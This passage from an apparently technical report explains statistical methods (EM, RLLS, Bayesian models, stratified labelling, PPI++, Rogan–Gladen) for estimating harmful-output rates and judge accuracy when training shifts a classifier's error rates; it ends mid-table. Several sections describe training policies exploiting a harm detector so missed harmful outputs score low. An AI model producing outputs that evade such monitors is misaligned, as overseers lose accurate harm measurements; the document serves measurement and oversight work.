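Saerens and colleagues, whose prior-odds formula appears above, also proposed a way to find the new base rate. Their method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between guessing unknown labels and updating an estimate from those guesses:

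1. Start with the source base rate as the current estimate.
2. Use the prior-odds formula to adjust each output's probability of being harmful to the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Write p for the source base rate, q for the current estimate and s for the classifier's original score. The update is then

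new q = average of (q/p) × s ÷ [(q/p) × s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − s)]

In the harmfulness example, a calibrated score is 0.818 for a flagged output and 0.026 for an unflagged one. These are the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs that were harmful at calibration. After training, the detector flags 6.7% of outputs, and the updates run as follows:

| Update | Probability that a flagged output is harmful | Probability that an unflagged output is harmful | New estimate |
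|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.281 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Limit | 0.269 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

The first update averages the original scores and gives 7.9%, which is too high because the scores still reflect the old base rate. Each later update removes part of the remaining error. Stopping after three updates would leave an estimate nearly twice the true value, so a team should continue until the changes are tiny compared with the base rate.

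The final estimate is the base rate that makes the current scores most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local peak below the highest one. The method is quick because it needs only the classifier's scores and no retraining.

When the classifier returns only two possible scores, EM and inversion give the same estimate if the inversion estimate lies between 0 and 1. If it lies outside that range, EM converges to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The two methods can differ when the classifier returns graded scores.

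### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats each score as a true probability under the source distribution. The rows of the next table use different scores for the harmfulness example, but the detector flags the same outputs in each. In every row, 2% of outputs are harmful after training.

| | Score if flagged | Score if unflagged | Average score on the source | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
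| Calibrated | 0.818 | 0.026 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0% |

All three sets of scores have the correct average on the source data, so checking that average doesn't reveal the problem. Inversion gives 2% in every row because it uses measured error rates instead of the predicted probabilities.

Calibration therefore largely determines which method works better. Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on images after calibrating a neural network in several ways. Temperature scaling, a popular choice, divides all the network's raw scores by one constant, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. It often leaves the average predicted probability of a class too high or too low. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a separate constant for each class. With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling,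 an older method that fits a straight line to the log odds.

The comparison below is for CIFAR-10 with extreme changes in class proportions. It uses 8,000 labelled validation images and 8,000 unlabelled target images. The figures are mean squared errors in the importance weights, multiplied by 1,000.

| | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
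| EM | 20.6 | 24.0 | 0.5 |
| Inversion, using average scores | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Without calibration, EM had about ten times the error of inversion. Temperature scaling made EM slightly worse, but bias-corrected temperature scaling reduced EM's error to about a quarter of inversion's. Calibration made almost no difference to inversion's error.

Log loss, which penalises a low probability for the true class, was a better guide than expected calibration error to which calibration method would help. Expected calibration error was sometimes lower for methods that gave worse results after the shift, partly because the researchers calculated it only for each image's most probable class.

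### Small samples

Inverting the confusion matrix can give very inaccurate weights when there are few labels. On a dataset of eye scans with five grades of disease, Alexandari and colleagues simulated a fall in the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With 500 labelled scans, the mean squared error in the weights was 696 for inversion based on verdicts and 1.1 for EM with bias-corrected calibration. Errors as large as 696 occur when the measured confusion matrix happens to be nearly singular. With 1,500 scans, the error was 1.7 for inversion and 0.3 for EM.

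Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, proposed a more stable version of inversion called RLLS. It estimates how far each weight is from 1, the value that means no change. Write θ for the vector of these differences and b for the difference between the current verdict shares and the source ones. RLLS chooses the θ that minimises

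‖C × θ − b‖ + Δ × ‖θ‖

The first term measures how badly θ fits the current verdicts. The second penalises large changes, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in the measured confusion matrix. Developers can then multiply θ by a number between 0 and 1 to shrink the estimate further towards no change. Under the paper's simplest rule, they ignore the estimated shift when the sample is small.

With 500 labels on the eye scans, RLLS reduced the error from 696 to 2.2. Its error bound is tighter than Lipton and colleagues' by a factor equal to the number of classes, and requires no minimum sample size. *RLSbench*, a 2023 benchmark for adapting classifiers under relaxed versions of label shift, uses RLLS as its default estimator.

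The penalty makes no difference when the confusion matrix is far from singular. Because neither term is squared, the ordinary inverse remains the best solution as long as Δ is smaller than σ. In the harmfulness example, σ is 0.18 and a calibration set of 1,000 outputs would normally give a smaller Δ, so this step would still estimate 2%. RLLS helps most with weak classifiers, rare classes or very few labels.

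When it does shrink an estimate, the mistake is more dangerous if the rate of harmful outputs has risen since calibration than if it has fallen. A team that calibrated its detector when 20% of outputs were harmful and has since reduced that rate would underestimate its progress. A team that recalibrated at 2% and then had a relapse would underestimate the relapse.

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) gives the unknown base rates and error rates prior distributions, then updates them all together using the labelled counts and the current verdict counts. This shows the uncertainty directly, as a range of plausible base rates that never includes negative values. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, the estimate of how they split stays close to the prior instead of becoming wildly wrong.

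Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled outputs from the harmfulness example and 1,000 current ones, of which the detector flags 67. The best single estimate of the harmful share of current outputs is 2%, but with flat priors the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 4.6%. The team would be unwise to announce a tenfold improvement on this evidence.

Ziegler and Czyż compared their Bayesian model with inversion in simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled ones. The two methods' point estimates were about equally accurate, except that the Bayesian one did better when the classifier had fewer possible outputs than there were classes. For an ordinary detector, the main benefit is therefore a realistic interval. The prior can also include outside knowledge, such as the result of an earlier audit, but a strong prior centred on the last checkpoint's result could hide a sudden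 change.

### Why graded scores give better estimates

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that inversion and maximum likelihood are versions of the same procedure. Both summarize each output, then look for the class proportions that reproduce the current distribution of summaries. Inversion usually uses only the verdict, while maximum likelihood uses the full score.

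Both methods converge to the true base rate under label shift if the summary distinguishes the classes. For inversion, this means the confusion matrix must be invertible. Maximum likelihood has an equivalent requirement, and its scores must also be calibrated on the source data. With several classes, the predicted probabilities must match the observed frequencies jointly, not just one class at a time.

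The error of maximum likelihood has two parts: sampling error, which shrinks as developers score more current outputs, and error from miscalibration, which does not. In a simple two-class case, Garg and colleagues show that the error from miscalibration is proportional to the miscalibration multiplied by the size of the shift. The same judge can therefore give good estimates early in a training run and poor ones later if the shift has grown.

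In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood with calibrated scores had between a tenth and half the mean squared error of inversion. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on verdicts alone, this advantage disappeared, so the improvement comes from the extra information in the scores, not from the fitting method. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, a 2021 paper on the two-class problem, also finds that both maximum likelihood and an accurate classifier are important for efficient estimates.

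A small change to the harmfulness example shows how much information a verdict can discard. Suppose the detector divides its flags into strong and mild ones:

| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 60% | 0.5% |
| Mild flag | 30% | 4.5% |
| No flag | 10% | 95% |

The overall sensitivity and false-positive rate are still 0.90 and 0.05. But a strong flag is 120 times as likely on a harmful output as on a harmless one, while a mild flag is less than 7 times as likely. When 2% of outputs are harmful, maximum likelihood on the three categories needs half as many current outputs as inversion to reach the same precision.

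This calculation assumes the developers know the percentages in the table. With 800 labelled harmless outputs, they would expect four strong flags, so the 0.5% figure would be very uncertain. Garg and colleagues similarly warn that using more score categories with a fixed amount of labelled data can cause overfitting. Platt scaling reduces this risk because it fits only two numbers.

### Prompted judges have no known source base rate

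EM starts from a source base rate. For a classifier trained on labelled examples, this is normally the share of each class in the training data. A general language model prompted to act as a judge has no such training set. Its probabilities reflect its general training and the wording of the prompt.

One substitute is the judge's implicit prior, its average predicted probability on a sample of source outputs. Developers can calculate it without labels. Alexandari and colleagues had already recommended the same calculation for trained classifiers. They proved that, given enough data and no shift, EM will wrongly find a shift unless its starting base rate equals the classifier's average predicted probability.

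An implicit prior does not correct a judge's bias, though. Suppose a prompted judge separates harmful from harmless outputs as well as the detector does, but its odds of harm are always three times too high. It scores the outputs that the detector flags at 0.931 and the rest at 0.073. Its average score on the source is 26%, although only 20% of the outputs there are harmful.

| | Estimate before training (20% harmful) | Estimate after training (2% harmful) |
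|---|---|---|
| Average score, uncorrected | 26% | 13% |
| EM starting from the true base rate, 20% | 31% | 8.0% |
| EM starting from the implicit prior, 26% | 26% | 6.1% |
| EM after recalibrating with source labels | 20% | 2.0% |

Starting from the true base rate gives a worse estimate than starting from the implicit prior, both before and after training. Neither starting point is correct, because these scores would be calibrated only if 43% of source outputs were harmful, and developers need labels to discover that figure. They can therefore use an implicit prior to tell that harm has fallen sharply, but not how much remains.

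*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested implicit priors on real models. Typed decision models return a probability for each user-supplied option instead of generating text. The main test used Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, on five public datasets. To simulate label shift, the researchers resampled the test examples so that only the class proportions changed.

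The implicit priors were often far from the true proportions. In one dataset of social media posts, 31% were hate speech, but the three decision models' average probabilities for this class were between 44% and 58%. A developer who used such an average to estimate the rate of hate speech would overstate it considerably.

EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's expected calibration error after the shift on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on social media posts. The effect on the other three datasets was not statistically significant. Starting from the true class proportions made Jev's calibration on the two poorly calibrated datasets worse than no correction. On financial news, the error was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true proportions.

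Using labels helped much more. On social media posts, EM with the implicit prior reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.254, but EM after bias-corrected calibration, which uses labels, reduced it to 0.071. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors that existed before the shift.

EM also cannot correct a probability of exactly zero, because zero times any weight is still zero. Jev returned probabilities rounded to two decimal places and gave the correct class a probability of zero on 0.4–7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. Developers who use a judge with rounded scores should check for this, especially when the class they care about is rare.

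This study mainly measured calibration, but in a separate simulation with 150 classes, Iqbal and colleagues also measured the distance between the estimated and true class proportions. This distance was 0.355 without correction and 0.069 after EM with calibrated scores. With underconfident scores, it was 0.093 when EM started from the implicit prior and 0.118 when it started from the true one. Label shift held by design in all these experiments, and none of the models was judging a policy during training, so developers should probably expect worse results in a real run.

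### Updating the estimate one example at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method called LEIP. It first counts the predicted classes of the examples the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining examples in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it adjusts the classifier's probabilities to the current class proportions, picks the most probable class and adds it to the count. Finally, it relabels every example using the resulting proportions, and the new counts are the estimate.

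LEIP needs a weaker form of calibration than EM, because only the most probable class has to be correct after each adjustment. On CIFAR-10 with moderate shifts, 2,500 validation images and bias-corrected calibration, its mean squared error was 0.00057, compared with 0.00123 for EM and 0.00147 for RLLS. Good calibration still mattered, since RLLS was more accurate than both LEIP and EM when scores were uncalibrated and shifts were extreme. On MNIST, LEIP was slightly worse than EM in every test that used ordinary temperature scaling.

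LEIP could fail badly on a rare class. In the harmfulness example, the outputs the detector classifies most confidently are all unflagged, so LEIP would start with a count of zero harmful outputs. The prior-odds formula would then give every flagged output a zero probability of harm, and the final estimate would be 0%. Even if LEIP started from the true base rate of 2%, it would count every flagged output as harmless, because a flagged output has only a 27% probability of being harmful. EM avoids this problem by adding up probabilities instead of choosing a class for each output. LEIP is better suited to classifiers that are nearly always right, like those in the paper's experiments, than to detectors of rare harm.

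### Choosing an estimator

| Available information | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject verdicts and many labelled source outputs | Rogan–Gladen formula | An unnoticed change in the false-positive rate |
| Verdicts and few labelled source outputs | Bayesian model | A strong prior can hide a real change |
| Several classes, with few labels or a weak classifier | RLLS | Estimates may stay too close to the old proportions |
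| Graded scores and enough source labels to calibrate them | Bias-corrected calibration, then EM | Remaining miscalibration matters more as the shift grows |
| A prompted judge and no labels | EM with the implicit prior | The judge's bias remains, so the level may be wrong |
| A frozen classifier that also supplies the reward | A fresh labelled sample, as the next section explains | Estimates without new labels may be badly wrong |

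If pooled error rates depend on the mix of easy and hard prompts, developers should estimate the base rate separately for each difficulty band. They can then average the estimates, weighting each by the number of prompts in its band. Each band needs enough labelled outputs, so a few broad bands usually work better than many narrow ones.

Running both inversion and EM is also useful when graded scores are available, because under label shift the two should agree apart from sampling and calibration error. Suppose the false-positive rate in the example with strong and mild flags rises from 5% to 6%, and all the new false positives are mild flags. Inversion then gives a base rate of 3.2%, while EM on the three categories gives 2.3%, because mild flags are weaker evidence of harm. With enough data, this difference would be a clear warning that the label shift assumption may not hold.

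Agreement between inversion and maximum likelihood is less informative, because both can be wrong in the same direction. In the earlier example of hidden harm, 3.8% of outputs were harmful and the newly missed ones scored in the middle band. Both methods would estimate about 2%.

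## Checking error rates with a small labelled sample

Developers would find the harm that inversion and maximum likelihood both missed by labelling a sample of current outputs. A few hundred labels are often enough if they choose the outputs carefully.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Labelling a small random sample gives an imprecise estimate of a detector's sensitivity when harmful outputs are rare. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten harmful ones. If the detector flags nine of those ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

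Labelling only flagged outputs finds harmful ones much faster, because 27% of flagged outputs are harmful, but it gives no information about the harmful outputs the detector missed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) relates this to verification bias, a problem known from medical testing, where the rule for choosing which cases to check determines which errors can be found.

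A better method is to sample within score bands and then correct for the uneven sampling:

1. Sample tens of thousands of outputs from the current policy on the calibration prompts. Score them with the frozen classifier and record the share in each score band.
2. Choose outputs at random within each band, taking more from some bands than their size would justify.
3. Have people label these outputs by the same standard as the calibration data, without seeing the scores.
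4. Weight each label by its band's share of all outputs, divided by the number of labels from that band.
5. Calculate the base rate, sensitivity and specificity from the weighted totals.

Choi and colleagues show that the weighted estimate of the base rate is unbiased even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only sort outputs into groups. If h is the harmful share within a band, the variance of the estimate is approximately

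sum over bands of (band's share of outputs)² × h × (1 − h) ÷ (labels from the band)

The variance is lowest when the number of labels from each band is proportional to the band's share of outputs times √(h(1 − h)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The table below shows roughly how it divides 500 labels for the harmfulness detector with three score bands and 2% harmful outputs. The standard error of the harmful share is then 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 2,100 labels to reach 0.30.

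| Score band | Share of outputs | Labels | Harmful, under label shift (2% harmful) | Harmful, if 3.8% are harmful and missed ones score in the middle | Harmful, if 3.8% are harmful and missed ones score like harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 7% | 220 | 59 | 62 | 62 |
| Middle | 15–16% | 100 | 0.8 | 11 | 2.6 |
| Low | 77–78% | 180 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Harmful but unflagged | | | 1.0 | 11 | 6.1 |

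The weights are essential. In the last column, the detector's true sensitivity has fallen to 50%, but 62 of the 68 harmful outputs in the sample are flagged, so a team that ignored the weights would calculate 91% and conclude that nothing had changed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a similar warning about precision, the share of flags that are correct. Oversampling flagged or difficult outputs changes the base rate in the sample and may also change the error rates within each class.

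Neyman allocation requires a guess at the harmful share in each band, and the obvious source is the classifier the team is checking. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) forms its bands from a judge's confidence and uses a similar estimate of uncertainty to divide the labels. This works well if the judge's confidence is low when it is wrong. But training against a detector favours harmful outputs that receive confidently low scores, and a plan based on those scores puts fewer labels in the bands that contain them. In the last column, a random sample of 500 would contain nine or ten missed harmful outputs instead of six. Developers should therefore keep a large share of their labels for low-scoring outputs, or label a small pilot sample before dividing the rest.

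For common classes, how labels are divided among the confidence bands matters less, as long as it roughly follows band size. Choi and colleagues used repeated samples of 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, where its actual accuracy was 80.5%. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every band received the same number of labels, 2.5 points when labels followed band size, and 2.4 points with the ideal Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points.

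### Comparing the results with calibration

The false-positive rate is the easier of the two error rates to check. Labelling 220 flagged outputs gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a random sample of 500. The original calibration, which used 800 harmless outputs, is now the less precise measurement, with a standard error of 0.8 points. A rise from 5% to 5.9% would therefore not be statistically significant, even though it would raise the estimated harmful share from 2% to about 3%. Developers can use the more precise new value without first proving that the rate has changed.

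Sensitivity depends on the few harmful outputs that the detector missed. Under label shift, the sample should contain about one of these. If the team raises an alarm at four or more, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. The team would detect the hidden harm almost always when missed outputs score in the middle, and about 86% of the time when they score like harmless outputs.

Measuring the new sensitivity precisely is much harder, because each label in the low band represents 14 times as many outputs as a label in the high band. If a sample contains 59 harmful outputs that were flagged and one from the middle band that was missed, the estimated sensitivity is 92%. One more harmful output from the low band would reduce the estimate to 75%.

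It is often more practical to set an upper limit on how much harm the detector has missed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did a calculation of this kind for AI scanners that look for faults in records of benchmark runs. To rule out a fault rate above 5% after finding no faults, they needed about 75 records if human reviewers catch 80% of faults, and about 120 if a scanner catches 50%. The general rule, at 95% confidence, is

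labels needed ≈ 3 ÷ (highest acceptable rate × share of cases that reviewers catch)

To show that fewer than 1% of unflagged outputs are harmful, a team needs to label about 300 of them and find none harmful. If its labelers recognise only 80% of harmful outputs, it needs to label about 375.

Labelers may also disagree with one another. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit of a production judge that rates search and recommendation results as irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant. The auditors oversampled the rarer ratings and used inverse selection weights, as in the procedure above. They collected 900 blinded ratings of 300 items, but the ratings were unanimous for only 118 items. An error rate could therefore change by a few percentage points because the labelers changed, which is another reason to relabel some old outputs.

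The same audit shows how to calculate intervals when labels are not independent. The auditors resampled their data 10,000 times, keeping each user's items together and the number of items from each rating fixed. Developers can do the same, using score bands instead of ratings and prompts instead of users.

Detecting a large change takes far fewer labels. In the earlier ideal case B, where training rewards the classifier's verdict rather than the true label, the false-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Of 100 random outputs, about 36 are incorrect, and the classifier accepts 16 of those instead of the four expected at the original rate.

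### Five estimators and what each assumes

A team with some labels can combine them with the classifier's verdicts in several ways. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares five estimators of the base rate. Each assumes that a different quantity is the same in the labelled outputs and the current ones.

The last two columns show the estimators' results for cases A and B, using only labels from the starting policy. That policy was correct 30% of the time, and the classifier accepted 34% of its outputs.

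| Estimator | Calculation | What must stay the same | Case A (truth 0.760) | Case B (truth 0.638) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Share that the classifier accepts now | Nothing, but false positives and false negatives must cancel | 0.708 | 0.792 |
| Calibration only | Share correct among the labelled outputs | The base rate | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Difference estimator | Raw rate, plus the average of label minus verdict on the labelled outputs | The average error of the verdicts | 0.668 | 0.752 |
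| Conditional calibration | Current verdict shares, multiplied by the share correct for each verdict | The probability of the truth given the verdict | 0.576 | 0.638 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Raw rate, corrected with the old error rates | The probability of the verdict given the truth | 0.760 | 0.865 |

Rogan–Gladen is exact in case A, but in case B it overstates accuracy by 23 percentage points and is the worst of the four methods that use current verdicts. Conditional calibration is exact in case B, but it understates accuracy by 18 points in case A, where it is the worst of the four. A team that chose either method without knowing which case it faced could get a much less accurate estimate than the raw rate.

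The difference estimator is wrong in both cases. The classifier's acceptance rate was 4 points above the true accuracy at the start, so the estimator subtracts 4 points from the current rate. In case A, the current rate is already 5 points too low, so the correction increases the error to 9 points. In case B, the current rate is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is still 11 points too high.

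*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan–Gladen because it was the only one of the five that stayed unbiased in a simulated shift. The simulation held sensitivity at 0.9 and specificity at 0.7 and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. It therefore resembles case A by design and does not test what happens when training changes the error rates.

### The confidence interval and the division of labels

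The paper also gives a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate. It uses the variance formula from the previous section, with a few adjustments for small samples. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Add one success and one failure to the counts behind the sensitivity, and do the same for the specificity.
2. Add about two accepted and two rejected outputs to the current verdicts.
3. Recalculate the estimate and its standard error, and move the centre of the interval by a small correction term.
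4. Extend the interval by 1.96 standard errors on each side, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

In the harmfulness example, with 1,000 labelled outputs and 1,000 current ones, this gives an interval from 0% to 4.6%. The Bayesian model gave almost the same upper limit.

In simulations where the error rates stayed fixed, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never did, except where the judge's errors cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials. These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to detect most changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

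Developers can narrow the interval by choosing how many labelled examples of each class to use. For a judge of correctness, the paper's rule is

incorrect examples ÷ correct examples ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ

where p is the share of current outputs that the judge accepts, and κ is its error rate on incorrect outputs divided by its error rate on correct ones. Developers estimate κ from a pilot of about ten examples per class.

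For the harmfulness detector, p is 0.067 and κ is 0.5, so the rule gives ten harmless examples for each harmful one. Choi and colleagues derive a version that uses the true base rate and gives 36 to one. The two ratios yield nearly the same precision, but an equal split would increase the calibration part of the standard error by about a third.

The ten-to-one rule minimises uncertainty about the base rate, assuming that the error rates have not changed, but it is poorly suited to checking whether sensitivity has fallen. It also requires examples whose true class is already known. Choi and colleagues point out that finding them may take extra screening, which calculations of label savings usually leave out. With 500 labels, the rule calls for about 45 harmful examples, and at a 2% base rate a team would have to label more than 2,000 random outputs to find them. The team could not take them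 from the flagged outputs instead, because measured sensitivity would then always be 100%.

### Why fresh labels work in both cases

The difference estimator is unbiased in both cases if the labelled outputs come from the current policy. Suppose the classifier accepts a current output with probability p, and the true base rate is θ. The expected verdict is p, and the expected value of label minus verdict is θ − p. The estimator adds the two, so its expected value is θ whatever mistakes the classifier makes.

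This method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses a model's predictions on many examples and a few true labels to correct their average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. If the number of current verdicts is very large, its variance is

[share of wrong verdicts − (θ − p)²] ÷ number of labels

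In case A, the classifier is wrong on 10% of outputs, and combining it with 300 fresh labels gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the labels alone. In case B, it is wrong on 17%, and the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.8. The classifier therefore still reduces the number of labels needed after training has exploited it, and the team does not need to know which case it is in.

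Rogan–Gladen and conditional calibration also converge to the truth with fresh labels, because the developers then measure the relevant probabilities on the current policy, but Rogan–Gladen is still imprecise when J is small. Weighting labels by score band is conditional calibration that uses bands instead of verdicts.

For rare classes, the simple difference estimator can be worse than ignoring the classifier. At 2% harm, the detector's false positives outnumber all the harmful outputs and add noise to the correction. A refined version called PPI++ reduces this noise with a factor λ:

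estimate = average label + λ × (share flagged now − share flagged among the labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the best λ as approximately θ(1 − θ)J ÷ [p(1 − p)], or 0.27 in this example. The next table compares the standard errors from 500 fresh labels when 2% of outputs are harmful and the team has scored enough outputs to know the flagged share almost exactly.

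| How the team uses 500 labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | 1.2 |
| Random sample, difference estimator | 1.0 |
| Random sample, labels alone | 0.63 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.55 |
| Sample chosen by score band, then weighted | 0.30 |

In this example, choosing the right outputs to label improves precision more than choosing the best formula for a random sample.

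With real judges, the Rogan–Gladen correction often doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, and compared the number of labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. Calibration required fewer labels for only 6 of 56 judge–model pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, which a judge can do by accepting nearly every answer from a strong model. Calibrating it would have required four times as many labels as direct measurement.

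*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reaches a similar conclusion. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected judge to be more precise than using the same number of labels directly. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the paper's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The correction is most useful when the labels already exist and the error rates still hold.

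### Youden's J as a warning

Teams often compare two checkpoints. If the classifier has the same error rates on both, the false-positive rate cancels, and the difference in true accuracy is the difference in acceptance rates divided by J. If the error rates differ, the estimated improvement includes the effect of that difference.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* studies this problem for pairs of models. It proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison: whether J is large enough for each model, and whether the difference in J between the models, written ΔJ, is close to zero. If a team uses error rates from model B to correct the acceptance rate of model A, the resulting bias is

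[accuracy of A × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − accuracy of A) × (difference in specificity)] ÷ J of B

where each difference is A's value minus B's.

In the paper's simulation, two models had true accuracies that differed by 5 percentage points. When J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates was more biased than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The coverage of PPI++ with separate labels for each model was close to the intended 95%.

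A test on real answers produced a more serious failure. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and an answer key determined which answers were correct. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13, so the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference came from sensitivity, as the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

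| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma (truth +4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number as for Qwen alone | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any advantage. The bias formula predicts that the estimate of Gemma's own accuracy would be about 46 points too low, and it was 52 points too low. With separate error rates, the interval no longer ruled out an advantage for Gemma, but it was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its advantage, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

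PPI++ does not remove the need for separate labels. If developers apply it to one model with labels from another, only λ = 1/J removes the bias, and the formula then becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Even when the interval for ΔJ includes zero, a shared correction can mislead, because a difference in J too small for the calibration sample to detect can still reverse a close comparison. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval from −16 to −3.

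Two checkpoints from one run are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the errors may be smaller. But the improvement between checkpoints is often small too, and training against the judge can change J in one direction. In case B, J falls from 0.80 to 0.53, and using the original value gives an estimated gain of 57 points when the true gain is 34.

### Calibrated scores and a second test

Rogan–Gladen reduces each score to a verdict, but Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep the full score. They use labelled outputs to fit a curve that converts each score into an expected label, then average the converted scores over all current outputs. If they have labels from the current outputs, they can also add the average residual (the label minus the converted score). This correction works like the difference estimator, with converted scores in place of verdicts.

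They compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, giving each method the same number of labels. The judge's J averaged 0.41. Their method's typical error was 0.4 percentage points, against 6.1 for Rogan–Gladen with its best threshold, and its intervals were nine times narrower. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

The advantage depended on the calibration data having about the same base rate as the test data. With the test base rate at about 51%, Landesberg and Narayan's estimate was 14 points too low when they changed the calibration base rate to 30%, and 14 points too high when they changed it to 70%. The converted scores corrected only about a third of the difference between the two base rates. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points throughout. Training is supposed to change the base rate, so a curve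 fitted at the start will tend to understate progress if the shift is label shift.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the curve on each new policy with 50 to 200 labels. If the average residual differs clearly from zero, developers should refit the curve or stop reporting absolute levels. In their main experiment, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. A curve fitted on one model's responses passed this test for three other configurations. It failed for a fourth, which had been instructed to be unhelpful, and overstated that configuration's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors can also cancel and leave an average residual of zero, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate score ranges when more detail matters.

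This test complements the check on error rates. In case A, the old probabilities for each verdict give an average residual of 0.18. With 50 labels, the standard error is 0.04, so the test would nearly always fail, even though sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In case B, the error rates change, but the average residual is zero. Using the same labelled sample for both checks therefore helps to identify the kind of shift:

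| Sensitivity and specificity | Average residual | Likely explanation | What developers can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Not zero | Label shift, as in case A | The old error rates |
| Changed | Zero | Covariate shift, as in case B | The old probabilities for each score or verdict |
| Unchanged | Zero | Little relevant change | Both |
| Changed | Not zero | A mixture, or new kinds of output | Neither, so estimates should rely on fresh labels |

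"Unchanged" means only that the sample found no clear difference. With few harmful examples, it may be unable to distinguish the rows.

### How much a few target labels are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well a judge's calibration carries over from one kind of task to another in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Their main experiment used eight small open models to judge answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They fitted a calibration on 24 labelled answers from one domain and applied it to another, for 448 combinations of model and domain pair. They compared each transferred calibration with one fitted on 16 answers from the new domain.

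| Method | Average change in Brier score (lower is better) | Combinations made worse |
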